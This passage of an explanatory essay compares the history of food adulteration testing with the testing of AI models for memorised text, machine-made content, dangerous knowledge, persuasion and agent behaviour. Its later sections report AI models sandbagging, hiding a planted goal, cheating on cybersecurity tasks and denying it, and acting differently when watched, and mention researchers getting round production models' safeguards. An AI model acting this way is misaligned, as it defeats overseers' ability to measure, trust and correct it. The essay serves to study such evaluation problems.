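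The animal-drug rule supports the essay's argument. In 1977 the FDA loosened its required detection limit a hundredfold by changing the acceptable risk, and no laboratory result could have determined which figure was right. But measurement did settle some of the dispute over DES. In the early 1960s people could honestly believe that the drug left no residue in beef, until the experiments with radioactive implants showed that it did. That narrowed the dispute to the better question of whether the remaining traces mattered.

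The essay also warns against using gaps in measurement as a reason to ignore harms people can already see, such as discriminatory hiring tools. It quotes the risk consultant Peter Sandman, who thought experts lose the public's trust when they consider only the hazard they can calculate and dismiss what makes people angry. The warning is fair, although the essay concedes that public anger is also a poor guide to which risks are large.

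AI regulators could not simply copy the FDA's calculation, because it needs an estimate of how harm changes with dose, and nobody has a comparable formula for turning a model's evaluation score into a probability of harm. Compute thresholds skip that step by regulating an input. Another difference, according to the essay, is that small changes to a model can alter how safe it is. DES is the same molecule in every implant, so one validated assay can serve for years, but an AI developer that supplied a good test for one version of its model might have to validate it again for the next.

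## Whether tests survive sellers who know them

People who adulterate food want to hide what they add, and they can read the same journals as the analysts. The maker of an animal drug has no reason to hide the drug from an assay it supplied. The case for waiting for a food test therefore depends partly on how long the test keeps working after adulterators have read about it. A milk preservative, an industrial chemical and cheap syrup all got past standard tests, but for different reasons.

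### Mystin

From the mid-1890s some British dairymen kept milk from souring by adding formalin, a solution of formaldehyde in water. In a 1901 survey that Atkins cites, 18% of the dairy farmers and traders who replied were using it. In 1906 the Local Government Board, then responsible for public health, set out a limit of one part of formaldehyde in 100,000. The trade had been using between one part in 32,000 and one in 82,000, so even the lowest doses were above the limit.

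The usual test for formaldehyde came from Otto Hehner, who had also helped develop the butter test. The analyst poured strong sulphuric acid gently into a tube of milk so that it settled at the bottom. If the milk contained formaldehyde, a violet ring formed where the two liquids met.

Mystin was a preservative designed to defeat this test. It contained 0.30% formaldehyde and 9.85% sodium nitrite, which stopped the violet colour from forming. It also contained peppermint essence to cover the smell.

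Government chemists learned about Mystin, a preservative, from its advertising. The Local Government Board often saw advertisements for preservatives, and any analyst could detect most of them. Mystin's sellers claimed that analysis could not detect their product, and they sent samples and a circular to farmers and milk vendors, according to the *British Food Journal* of March 1912. G. W. Monier-Williams analysed the product itself for the Board and published what was in it.

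After that the trick was easy to counter, because fresh milk contains hardly any nitrite and chemists had used a sensitive colour test for it since the nineteenth century. Hansard records that on 26 February 1912 the Board's president, John Burns, told the Commons that nitrite was a drug "with a powerful physiological action" and that draft regulations would forbid any preservative in milk. Under such a ban, an analyst who found added nitrite would not need to find the formaldehyde as well.

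Mystin's sellers had to tell strangers that it was undetectable in order to sell it, which is how the Board found out about it. A large dairy that invented the same mixture for its own use could have kept it secret for much longer.

### Melamine

Melamine, a chemical used to make plastics, did far more harm. In 2008 China's national standard required raw milk to contain at least 2.95% protein. Laboratories measured protein by a method that Johan Kjeldahl, a Danish brewery chemist, had published in 1883. The analyst breaks the milk down in hot sulphuric acid, measures the nitrogen and multiplies it by 6.38, because milk protein is about 15.7% nitrogen. This works well on honest milk, in which nearly all the nitrogen comes from protein. But the method also counts nitrogen from other sources, and melamine is about two-thirds nitrogen:

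0.666 × 6.38 ≈ 4.25

Each gram of melamine therefore counts as more than four grams of protein. Suppose a dealer has 100 kilograms of milk with 3.2% protein and adds 25 kilograms of water. The protein falls to 2.56%, below the standard. About 115 grams of melamine would raise the reading to 2.95%.

Melamine can form stones in a baby's kidneys. By the end of November 2008, China's health ministry had counted about 294,000 children affected by contaminated formula. More than 50,000 had been hospitalized, and the ministry linked six deaths to the formula.

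No routine test revealed the fraud. Parents had been complaining to Sanlu, one of China's largest makers of infant formula, since December 2007, and in 2008 doctors in Gansu province saw an unusual number of babies with kidney stones. In early August a laboratory found melamine in Sanlu's powder, but the company and city officials kept this from the public for more than a month. Fonterra, a New Zealand dairy company that owned 43% of Sanlu, told its own government, which alerted Beijing. Sanlu announced a recall on 11 September. Inspectors then checked infant formula from 109 companies and found melamine in products from 22 of them.

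They could check so many quickly because chemists already knew how to find melamine. In 2007 American investigators had traced the deaths of cats and dogs to pet food containing melamine, which Chinese suppliers had added to wheat gluten to make it look richer in protein. Regulators therefore had more than a year's warning, but they did not look for melamine in milk.

In October 2008 China published a standard with three tests specific to melamine, all of which begin with chromatography. The simplest then measures how much ultraviolet light the melamine absorbs, and can reliably measure as little as 2 milligrams per kilogram. The other two identify melamine by mass spectrometry, which measures the masses of its molecules and their fragments, and the more sensitive one can measure 0.01 milligrams per kilogram. China's limit for infant formula was 1 milligram per kilogram, so laboratories needed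 mass spectrometry to enforce it.

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations body that sets international food standards, adopted the same limit for powdered infant formula in 2010. It allowed 2.5 milligrams per kilogram in other food and in animal feed, and in 2012 it set a limit of 0.15 milligrams per kilogram for liquid infant formula. The limits are above zero because traces of melamine reach food from plastics and an insecticide. A cheat still gains little by staying just under them, since 2.5 milligrams in a kilogram of milk raises the protein reading by only about 0.001 percentage points. Dealers who toned milk, by contrast, could profit by stopping just short of the fat limit.

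Kjeldahl's test measured nitrogen as a proxy for protein, so anyone who found a cheaper source of nitrogen could defeat it. An assay for melamine detects only melamine, so a dealer could switch to urea or another nitrogen-rich compound. Dairy chemists already had a better general test, which used acid to make the protein clump together and measured only the nitrogen in the clumps. Melamine and most other small molecules stayed dissolved. This test can still be vulnerable to cheap protein from another source, and Chinese inspectors later began to check milk for protein extracted from leather scraps.

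### From corn syrup to rice syrup

Honey fraud has also changed in response to testing. In 2021, imported honey cost a little over €2 a kilogram in the European Union, and rice syrup cost 40 to 60 cents. An importer who replaced a fifth of the honey in a 20-tonne container with rice syrup would save about €7,000. The established isotope assay would not detect the syrup, because rice, like beet, is a C3 plant.

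*EU Coordinated action to deter certain fraudulent practices in the honey sector* (Ždiniaková, Lörchner and colleagues, 2023) describes the European Commission's attempt to find out how much imported honey contained added syrup. Between late 2021 and February 2022, officials in 15 EU countries, Norway and Switzerland took random samples from 320 consignments, mostly at border posts. They sent the samples to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service.

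The centre's chemists looked for six signs of added syrup and called a honey suspicious if it showed any of them. They found 147 consignments suspicious, 46% of those tested, including 66 of the 89 from China and 14 of the 15 from Turkey. An EU survey from 2015 to 2017 had put the figure at 14%. The chemists used better methods the second time, so fraud may not have tripled.

One newer method measures the carbon isotopes in each of the honey's sugars separately. In genuine honey the sugars come from the same nectar, so their readings should nearly match. Added syrup can disturb the match even if it comes from a C3 plant. The Commission expected its isotope tests to detect maize or cane syrup above 1%, but rice, wheat or beet syrup only above 10%.

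The established isotope assay did not help identify the suspicious honeys. Ždiniaková and colleagues took this as a clear sign that adulterators had given up maize and cane syrup. The European Commission's *Questions and answers surrounding Honey adulteration* (2023) more cautiously allows that other syrups may have only partly replaced them. Small additions below the detection limit could also have got through. But if adulterators did switch, the old assay still keeps two common syrups out of honey, and adulterators could go back to them if laboratories stopped using it.

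The EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, examined computers and phone records and found that some exporters and importers were working together to pass the tests. They regularly had accredited laboratories analyse their blends of honey and syrup, then adjusted the blends so that customers and officials would not detect the syrup. Because they could buy the results from a laboratory, they didn't need to understand the chemistry.

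### Why suspicion was not proof

The survey recorded only whether a marker was present, so it could not show how much syrup a honey contained. Some markers can also be present for reasons other than adulteration. The chemists had flagged all ten of the consignments they listed as British, which gave the British government some reason to want the methods reviewed, and it asked a small group of experts to do so. In *Review of methods applied in the 'From the Hives' survey*, Walker, Elahi and colleagues (2025) thought the markers deserved very different weights.

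| Sign | Innocent explanations | Weight the reviewers gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched carbon isotopes | Natural variation, or the unusual chemistry of manuka honey | High |
| AFGP, a marker for rice syrup | Leftover bee feed, or traces from other products | High |
| Difructose anhydride, which forms when sugar is heated | Heat used to dry the honey | Undecided |
| Long chains of sugar | Honey taken from the hive before it was ripe | Low |
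| Mannose, a simple sugar | Occurs naturally in linden and chestnut honey | Low |

The signs of added syrup that the survey found most often were long sugar chains and mannose. The reviewers complained that the survey gave no detection limits for three of the markers, which made it hard to tell a natural trace from an added syrup. Beekeepers often feed their bees syrup to stop them starving, and some of it can end up in the honey. The reviewers thought that a syrup content below 5% to 10% was unlikely to indicate fraud, and they preferred to describe a honey as flagged "for further investigation" rather than suspicious.

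Using six signs, any one of which is enough, also increases the number of false positives. Suppose each sign wrongly appears in 3% of genuine honeys, independently of the others. The share of genuine honeys with at least one sign is then

1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 0.17, or 17%

The true rates are unknown, but even 17% would not explain away the survey. If the tests caught every adulterated honey, the corrected share would be

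(46 − 17) ÷ (100 − 17) ≈ 0.35, or 35%

The share of adulterated honey would be higher if the tests missed some. The survey is therefore good evidence that a lot of imported honey was adulterated, but much weaker evidence against the importer of any one consignment. The evidence was stronger in the 44% of suspicious cases where the chemists found at least two markers.

The methods were also outside the laboratory's accreditation, so a country that wanted to act might have to retest the honey. Most national authorities used their official methods, which the Commission admits are less effective at proving sophisticated adulteration. By 2023 they had investigated 44 businesses. The Commission gives the number sanctioned as seven in one place and nine in another. It found that inspecting premises, documents, computers and phones helped catch fraudsters, which supports the case for inspecting something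 other than the product.

### The honey directive

European law has forbidden packers to add anything to honey since at least 2001, so the ban is much older than the methods needed to enforce it against modern syrups. In 2023 the Commission said that legislators could not put new methods into the honey directive until scientists had validated them. The following year, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1438* (2024) gave the Commission until 14 June 2028 to lay down methods for detecting adulterated honey.

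Until then, countries must "whenever possible" use internationally recognised methods, such as those approved by Codex. But the Codex honey standard includes only old techniques for detecting fraud, according to a *Joint statement on honey adulteration* (2025) on the German beekeepers' association's website. So for now the law points officials towards the kind of test that adulterators have already learned to evade.

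The part of the directive that began to apply on 14 June 2026 requires packers to label blended honey with every country of origin and, usually, each country's percentage. They can no longer write only that a jar contains a blend of EU and non-EU honeys, though shops may sell old stock, as B.T.'s *Nye EU-regler skal vise hvor honningen kommer fra* (2026) reported in Denmark.

The directive allows a 5% tolerance for each country's share, calculated from the packer's own records. OLAF had already caught honey traders forging such records to hide the honey's origin. The Commission has until June 2029 to set methods for determining where honey was harvested, so the new label doesn't have a test yet either.

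*Protection of the European honey market* (2026), a letter written by a European Commission official in February, reports on HarmHoney, the project meant to supply methods for detecting syrup. Several laboratories were testing the methods to see whether their results agreed. The official expected results by the end of 2027, less than six months before the deadline, and wrote that the research "cannot be meaningfully accelerated".

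The European Beekeeping Association (2026) expects a longer wait. It estimates that turning the methods into standards, writing them into law and training laboratories will take at least another two to three years after validation, so officials would not have them fully in use until the end of 2029 at the earliest. The association's members compete with cheap imports and have an interest in raising alarm, but the steps it lists are real.

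The association also says that border officials often find suspicious honey but cannot refuse it, because their methods have no binding legal status. They pass the case to national authorities, many of which lack a method that would stand up in court. The association wants an official EU reference laboratory for honey. As of February 2026 the Commission was still asking its advisory group what such a laboratory should do.

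The EU's deadline has not yet produced a usable method, and nobody will know until 2028 whether it has worked. People who want the rule first could still say that the EU should have set the deadline in 2001.

### Known adulterants and whole profiles

The European Commission divides honey tests into those that detect specific markers and those that look for unusual patterns. A marker is easier to explain to a court, but an adulterator can sometimes avoid it. For example, Walker, Elahi and colleagues note that some rice syrups contain a lot of the marker AFGP and others very little, depending on the raw material and how they are made. A seller who knows about the test can buy a syrup with very little AFGP.

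Looking for one adulterant at a time also fails when nobody suspects the right one. In January 2013 the Food Safety Authority of Ireland announced that it had found horse DNA in 10 of 27 beefburger products, including a Tesco burger in which horse made up 29% of the meat. Laboratories had been able to identify species by their DNA for years, but hardly anyone, including food regulators, routinely looked for horse in beef, so sellers escaped detection without having to defeat the test.

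A test of a food's whole chemical profile, such as nuclear magnetic resonance, might have detected the melamine in Sanlu's powder even if the analyst had not known to look for it. Such a test is also harder to cheat, because the seller has to imitate many features at once. But it can flag a genuine product that is unusual, and it may show that a honey is abnormal without showing what is wrong with it. It is therefore better for choosing what to investigate than for proving an offence, unless the reference samples cover the kind of honey in dispute.

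Newer techniques also need checking. Pellegrin, Linsinger and Alvarellos (2026) call DNA sequencing promising for honey but say laboratories must first run trials on shared samples and compare it with existing methods.

### Open and secret methods

Courts need test methods to be public, but this also helps dishonest sellers. A regulator can reduce the conflict by publishing its methods without announcing which ones it will use on a particular shipment.

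Suppose a laboratory has six published tests and runs two of them, chosen at random, on each consignment. A seller has a blend that passes five of the tests but always fails the sixth. The chance of catching any one consignment is 2 in 6, or a third. Over ten consignments the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.98, or 98%

The defendant could still see the full method and data for the test that caught the blend. Random testing doesn't help against a blend that passes all six tests, but it makes the seller prepare for all six while the laboratory pays for only two. It also relies on the honey being the same whether or not it is being tested, whereas some AI models behave differently when they are under test.

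Reference data are harder to publish, because the companies that built the large honey databases want to keep them private. Britain's food ministry, Defra, and the Government Chemist's laboratory commissioned a group to work out how an outsider could judge whether a database was good enough. Defra's *Framework for Interrogation of Honey Authenticity Databases* lists the group's members, who included public analysts, honey laboratories, statisticians and a food law barrister. The framework covers questions such as which honeys a database represents and how its owner validated the method, and it includes safeguards for the owner. A court could then learn whether the reference range was sound without the owner having to give the database to every honey packer.

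Keeping test methods secret would not have stopped the companies that OLAF caught. They could submit one blend after another to a commercial laboratory and learn from the results how much syrup they could add, even if the laboratory never explained its method. An official laboratory could prevent this by keeping a test for itself and refusing private samples, but then honest importers could not use the test to avoid buying adulterated honey.

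Regulators can also use a secret or unproven test to decide whom to investigate and then build the case on other evidence, much as the EU did when it followed its survey with searches. This can catch a seller who keeps careful books and incriminating messages, but it may miss one who keeps neither.

Officials could also store samples and retest them when better methods arrive, since sellers can adjust a blend only to pass tests that already exist. Olympic officials caught more than 100 athletes by retesting samples from the 2008 and 2012 Games. This might also work for honey, which keeps for years, but the marker compounds would have to survive storage and the law would have to allow prosecutions that late.

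## AI behaviours that can be tested from outputs

An AI regulator can test the text, images and advice that a model produces, much as a public analyst tests food. These tests work best for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. Machine-made content, dangerous knowledge and persuasion are harder to test for, often for reasons similar to those that make food testing difficult.

### Memorised books and songs

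During training, a language model sometimes stores passages well enough to reproduce them word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured this for 200 books and 14 models that anyone can download. They took overlapping passages of 100 tokens from each book. For each passage they

1. gave the model the first 50 tokens,
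2. read off the probability it assigned to each of the next 50 tokens in the real book, and
3. multiplied those probabilities together.

If a model gave every correct token a 90% chance, it would produce the whole continuation only about once in 200 tries:

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%

Original prose is hard to predict, so even a small chance that a model will reproduce a passage exactly suggests that it has stored the passage. The researchers set their threshold at 0.1%.

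Most of the models had memorised little of most books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter book, and reproduced it almost perfectly when given the first few words. Across random passages from the whole collection, the same model had memorised only about 0.6%. That average is little use to a court deciding about a particular book. None of the models had memorised more than a tiny part of *Sandman Slim*, whose author, Richard Kadrey, sued Meta.

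The reference range here comes from text that the model cannot have been trained on. The researchers tested Llama on a novel published after its training, and the novel's original prose scored less than a trillionth of the threshold. Phi 4, which Microsoft had not trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced a few passages from a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, but these were quotations from the King James Bible and other well-known sources. A positive result therefore shows that a model was trained on the words, but does not identify which copy was used.

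In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) worked out how to choose the false-positive rate in advance. They gave the model OLMo 2 the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and of 5,000 similar passages written after its training ended.

| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced exactly | False-positive rate, from unseen passages |
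|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

With 10 tokens, about a quarter of the apparent hits (1.84 ÷ 7.54) could have occurred because the text was predictable. With 50 tokens, there was one apparent false positive, but the model turned out to have seen that passage.

The analyst can also rank the unseen passages by probability. To accept a 1% false-positive rate, the analyst takes the 50th highest score among the 5,000 and counts a passage as memorised only if it scores higher. The 1% rate applies to each passage separately, so a search through thousands of passages will still raise some false alarms. A low score doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorised a passage, because a different prompt might bring it out. Researchers in this field would rather miss a memorised passage than wrongly report one, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk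 in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). Criminal courts similarly would rather acquit a guilty defendant than convict an innocent one.

Litigants are already taking an interest in weaker tests. Liu and Mireshghallah (2026) report in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that commercial models reproduced up to 85–90% of other copyrighted books after they gave the models extra training on novels. Cooper (2026) objects in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this figure counts matches as short as five words, when the usual minimum is about 37, and pools them over 100 attempts at each excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed summaries, from which a good model might reconstruct a phrase it had never stored.

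Cooper accepts that the longest matches, of hundreds of words, are genuine. But the study did not run its whole procedure on books the models could not have seen, so nobody knows how much of the 85–90% is false. Cooper has a stake in the argument, having helped develop the rival method, but the missing comparison is a serious gap. Prospective plaintiffs had been asking Cooper about the study because they wanted to cite it. A court that relied on it would face much the same problem as the magistrates who relied on butter analyses in 1873.

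Most companies do not let outsiders see their models' probabilities, so researchers have to measure how much of a book a model will reproduce. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, obtained between 4% and 96% of the first Harry Potter book from four commercial models, though most of their experiments yielded 10% of a book or less. Two of the models refused until the researchers got round their safeguards. A model may therefore refuse because its safeguards work, even though it contains a copy of the book.

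German judges have accepted simpler evidence. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for musicians, used plainly worded prompts to ask ChatGPT for song lyrics and compared the answers with the originals. The court found this enough to prove memorisation, even without knowing what was in the training data (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). That conclusion seems reasonable for a long and distinctive lyric.

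GEMA also sued Suno, which makes a music generator. GEMA's staff entered a song's lyrics, title and style, but not its melody. According to the judgment of Munich Regional Court I (2026), they repeated the same prompt between 4 and 176 times per song, and GEMA said it chose the outputs that showed the infringement most clearly. One clear copy may be enough if the law forbids any copying, just as any amount of chicory was once too much. But estimating how often ordinary users get a copy requires all the results, including those GEMA did not choose.

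The judges did their own musicological analysis, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case*, and no referee laboratory exists for such disputes. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) notes that the OpenAI ruling is under appeal, and CMS says the Suno ruling could still change.

The courts also disagree about what the offence is. The Munich judges held that a model that can reproduce a song contains a copy of it. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) points out that this contradicts a British ruling in a case brought by the picture agency Getty. The difference matters in practice because, in the 2026 tests by Cooper and colleagues, Llama had memorised about 68% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12% was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts.

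### Machine-made text and images

A watermark is like the marker that an MP wanted to add to separated milk. The developer builds a hidden pattern into the output, and software designed to detect that pattern checks for it. A statistical detector works without an added pattern, by checking whether the work resembles other machine-made work.

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a well-known text watermark in 2023. Before the model picks each token, a secret rule divides its vocabulary into "green" tokens and the rest, and the software nudges the model towards green. Suppose half the vocabulary is green. Ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of

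√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7

A count of 140 is more than five standard deviations above the expected number, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 10 million passages. The analyst can calculate this false-positive rate without collecting human writing to establish a reference range, though repetitive text can make the calculation inaccurate. In the researchers' own tests, the detector found about 98% of watermarked passages of this length.

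Detecting a text watermark is much less reliable on short texts, and on factual answers where the model has little choice of words. Paraphrasing can also remove the watermark. Image watermarks are small changes to the pixels that can survive some cropping and compression but not every kind of editing. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can leave the watermark out. So although finding a watermark is good evidence that a machine made something, failing to find one is poor evidence that a person did.

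Statistical detectors can check text from any source, but their error rates depend on who wrote it. OpenAI reported that its own detector caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and withdrew it in 2023. The same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers and found an average false-positive rate of 61%. The detectors did much better on essays by American schoolchildren. People who write in a second language tend to use more predictable wording, which several detectors treated as a sign of AI writing. Laboratories similarly risked wrongly flagging Australian honey as adulterated when they compared it with European honey.

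Detectors have improved since then. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas compared several in 2025 and found that the best, Pangram, made almost no errors of either kind and could keep its false positive rate below 0.5%. But at a rate of 0.5%, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would still accuse 50 students. A student's drafts and notes would be better evidence than a second detector that looks for the same patterns. Each new model may also write differently, so somebody has to keep measuring the error rates.

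### Dangerous knowledge

The easiest way to test a model for dangerous knowledge is to ask it questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's model o3 scored 44%. The experts' score is a baseline for comparison and does not mark the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

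Answering questions is also different from helping somebody do the work. Researchers measure that help with an uplift trial, in which they set people a task, give a random half of them the model, and let the others use only ordinary sources such as the internet. In a trial that Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues reported in 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of virology-related laboratory tasks. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it.

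This was 4 people against 5, which is far too few to show that the AI made no difference. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. AI made success at a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are much more capable.

If a model gives correct and detailed help with a dangerous task, it has the ability being tested. If it fails, it may still have the ability, because the evaluators may have prompted it badly, given it too little time or left out a tool it needed, or the model may have underperformed on purpose. Nobody knows how often these tests miss a dangerous ability, because measuring that would require models whose dangerous abilities were already known by other means. The tests are therefore better at justifying precautions than at showing that precautions are unnecessary.

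### Persuasion

Researchers measure how persuasive a chatbot is with randomised experiments. A random half of the participants talk to a chatbot that argues for a position, and then everyone answers the same questions. Since only chance decided who talked to the chatbot, a difference between the two groups' answers that is too large to be luck must come from the conversation.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved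 opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

These experiments have a detection limit too, which depends on the number of participants. For a yes-or-no question that divides people about evenly, a rough rule for an 80% chance of detecting an effect is

people in each group ≈ 4 ÷ (effect)²

Detecting an effect of 21 percentage points takes about 90 people in each group, while detecting an effect of 1 point takes about 40,000. Researchers need fewer people if they also ask for opinions beforehand and record them on a finer scale than yes or no.

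Even a large effect proves little about one conversation. Suppose 40 of every 100 people support a policy without the chatbot, and 61 support it after talking to the chatbot. If the chatbot put nobody off, 40 of those 61 would have supported the policy anyway. The chance that the conversation persuaded any particular supporter is

21 ÷ 61 ≈ 0.34, or about a third

With an effect of 1 point, it is 1 ÷ 41, or about 2%. A covert campaign could therefore shift thousands of votes in a large electorate, yet no one could prove that it changed any particular person's mind.

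The size of an effect also doesn't show that anybody did anything wrong. People often change their minds because they hear a good argument, and the chatbot that was open about its purpose had a much larger effect. To prove manipulation, an investigator would do better to look for false claims in the transcript, or for instructions telling the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

### What to put in the sealed bottle

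When a British officer divided milk into three bottles, the authority, the seller and the referee could each test the same milk. A saved AI output is less useful because it shows what the system did once but doesn't let the other side repeat the test.

For an open-weight model, both sides can keep an identical copy of the model, which never goes sour. But the model is only part of what a user meets. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, describe the format of the prompt, the settings and the surroundings in which the system runs as part of what a test measures. Even the spacing of the text can change a score considerably. The software also usually picks among likely tokens at random. A full sample would have to include

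- the exact version of the model,
- the developer's hidden instructions and filters,
- any tools the model could use,
- the user's settings and earlier conversation, and
- the random numbers behind the answer.

For most commercial models, only the developer has all of this, and the developer keeps changing it. Ahmed and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in August and September 2025, and by late November Anthropic no longer offered it in its chatbot. A court case can easily last longer than that. Regulators could require developers to keep every version they release. Storing the files would cost little, but someone would also have to keep the surrounding software working.

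Customers can also change a model, as Liu and Mireshghallah did by training it further. A shopkeeper who relied on a supplier's warranty had to prove that he had sold the food in the same state as he bought it. A similar rule for AI would need a record of what the customer changed. In tests of persuasion, part of the sample is a person, and testers cannot repeat a conversation with someone who has already had it.

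### Tests of agents

Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, are harder to test than models that answer questions, because the evaluator has to build an environment for them to work in. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks. In one of them, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. Evaluators can catch this kind of flaw by testing a do-nothing agent as a control, just as food chemists run a blank sample alongside the real one.

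Evaluators often test an AI agent by having another AI model play the customer. In one study, the agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Agents also did worse on hard tasks, and better on moderately hard ones, with simulated customers than with real people.

Grading is the other weak point. Of 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban examined, 26 reported no statistic showing whether graders agreed more often than they would by chance. Raw agreement can be high by chance alone. Two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Caban picked the papers to illustrate different failures, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

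Caban also argues that such errors compound. If creating the tasks, simulating the users and grading the results preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of a test's validity, only 42% is left. This is a useful warning, but the percentages are invented and the errors may not be independent, so the agent that passed by doing nothing is more convincing evidence.

Watching agents in real use would avoid the artificial tasks but make the agents harder to compare. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, give the example of California, where companies testing driverless cars had to report each "disengagement", when the automated driving stopped and a person took over. A company that tested on quiet roads could report fewer than a rival with better cars. Similarly, a popular agent can cause more incidents than a rarely used one even if it is safer, so a regulator needs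 to know how much people use each agent and for what.

The table sets the four behaviours against the requirements for enforcing a rule.

| Requirement | Memorised text | Machine-made content | Dangerous knowledge | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the offence | Courts disagree on whether a model contains a copy | Clear for wholly machine-made work, unclear for edited work | No agreed level of danger | An effect is easy to define, manipulation is not |
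| Test with known error rates | False positives known for the best tests, misses unknown | Good for watermarks, variable for detectors | Rate of missed dangers unknown | Known for the average effect, not for one conversation |
| Reference range | Similar text the model has not seen | Calculated for watermarks; comparable human work for detectors | Experts, or people without the model | People who did not talk to the chatbot |
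| Access to samples | Full for open-weight models, usually outputs only for others | Easy, but the developer may hold the watermark's key | Best tests need the developer's help | Easy in experiments, hard for private conversations |
| Arbiter | Courts, with no referee laboratory | No official referee | No official referee | No official referee |
| Test that works when sellers know it | Partly, because filters can hide a copy | Weak against deliberate editing | Weak if the questions leak or the model underperforms | Partly, because a developer could tone down a model under study |

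## AI behaviours that a test may fail to reveal

Evaluators can check whether a model has memorised a book by comparing its output with the book, but they have no such reference for some of the behaviours that worry regulators most. For example, a model may fail a test of dangerous knowledge because it lacks the knowledge or because it is withholding it, and its answers may look the same in both cases.

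Public benchmarks offer little help. Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the model capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. About 62% of the relevant coverage concerned models' tendency to make things up, and none concerned evading human oversight. Developers and government institutes have had to build their own tests for evading oversight.

### Five behaviours and what would prove them

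Words such as "goal" and "deceive" describe patterns in what a model does. A regulator can use these words without deciding whether the model has a mind.

| Behaviour | Meaning | What an adequate test would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | Deliberately doing worse on a test than the model can | What the model can really do, and that the low score was no accident |
| Hidden goal | Consistently favouring an outcome that the model does not disclose | Which outcome explains its choices across many situations, including ones where it conflicts with instructions |
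| Deception | Leading people to believe something false when the model has the correct information | That the statement was false and the model was not simply mistaken |
| Acting differently when watched | Following a rule only when there are signs of a test or a monitor | How the model behaves in two situations that differ only in those signs |
| Omitting the real reason | Written reasoning that leaves out what led to the answer | That something missing from the text changed the answer |

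Deception can be the easiest of these to prove, because an agent's records may contradict what it says. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. The records prove that the denials were false, but not that the models classed what they had done as cheating, which a court would want to know if the offence required intent.

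### Sandbagging

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, showed in 2024 that a model could sandbag without being told to. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99% of multiplication questions correctly, but 34% after reading a document saying that a high score would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic skills. The researchers could measure this gap because they also had a version of the test in which the model had no reason to underperform, which an evaluator asking about dangerous viruses may not have.

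A very low score can give a sandbagging model away. On 200 questions with four options each, a model that knew nothing would get about 50 right by guessing, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 6

A model that got only 20 right would be almost five standard deviations below the score expected from guessing, so it can probably recognise the right answers and is avoiding them. But a mediocre score would not reveal this.

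In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a December 2025 paper by AISI researchers and colleagues, one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A second team studied the models' answers and internal activity and trained the models further, but could not reliably identify which ones did so.

Further training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the second team's sandbagging model to its full performance. Some of the honest models improved too, so a better score after training doesn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The researchers recommended using this training to obtain a true score rather than to identify models that sandbag. A true score is enough for a regulator who wants to know how dangerous a model is, but it would not support a fine for cheating on the test.

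### Searching for a planted goal

Researchers can test whether auditors are able to discover a hidden goal by training one into a model without telling the auditors what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published such an exercise in 2025. They trained a model to seek high scores from the software that rates its answers by exploiting that software's supposed flaws. One supposed flaw was that the software gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it did not belong. The model also avoided revealing the goal when asked.

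Four teams tried to find the model's hidden goal. The three that had access to its internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions, as a customer would, and failed. Anthropic later gave the task to an AI agent, which found the goal in 13% of its attempts. The figure rose to 42% when another agent pooled the results of many investigations.

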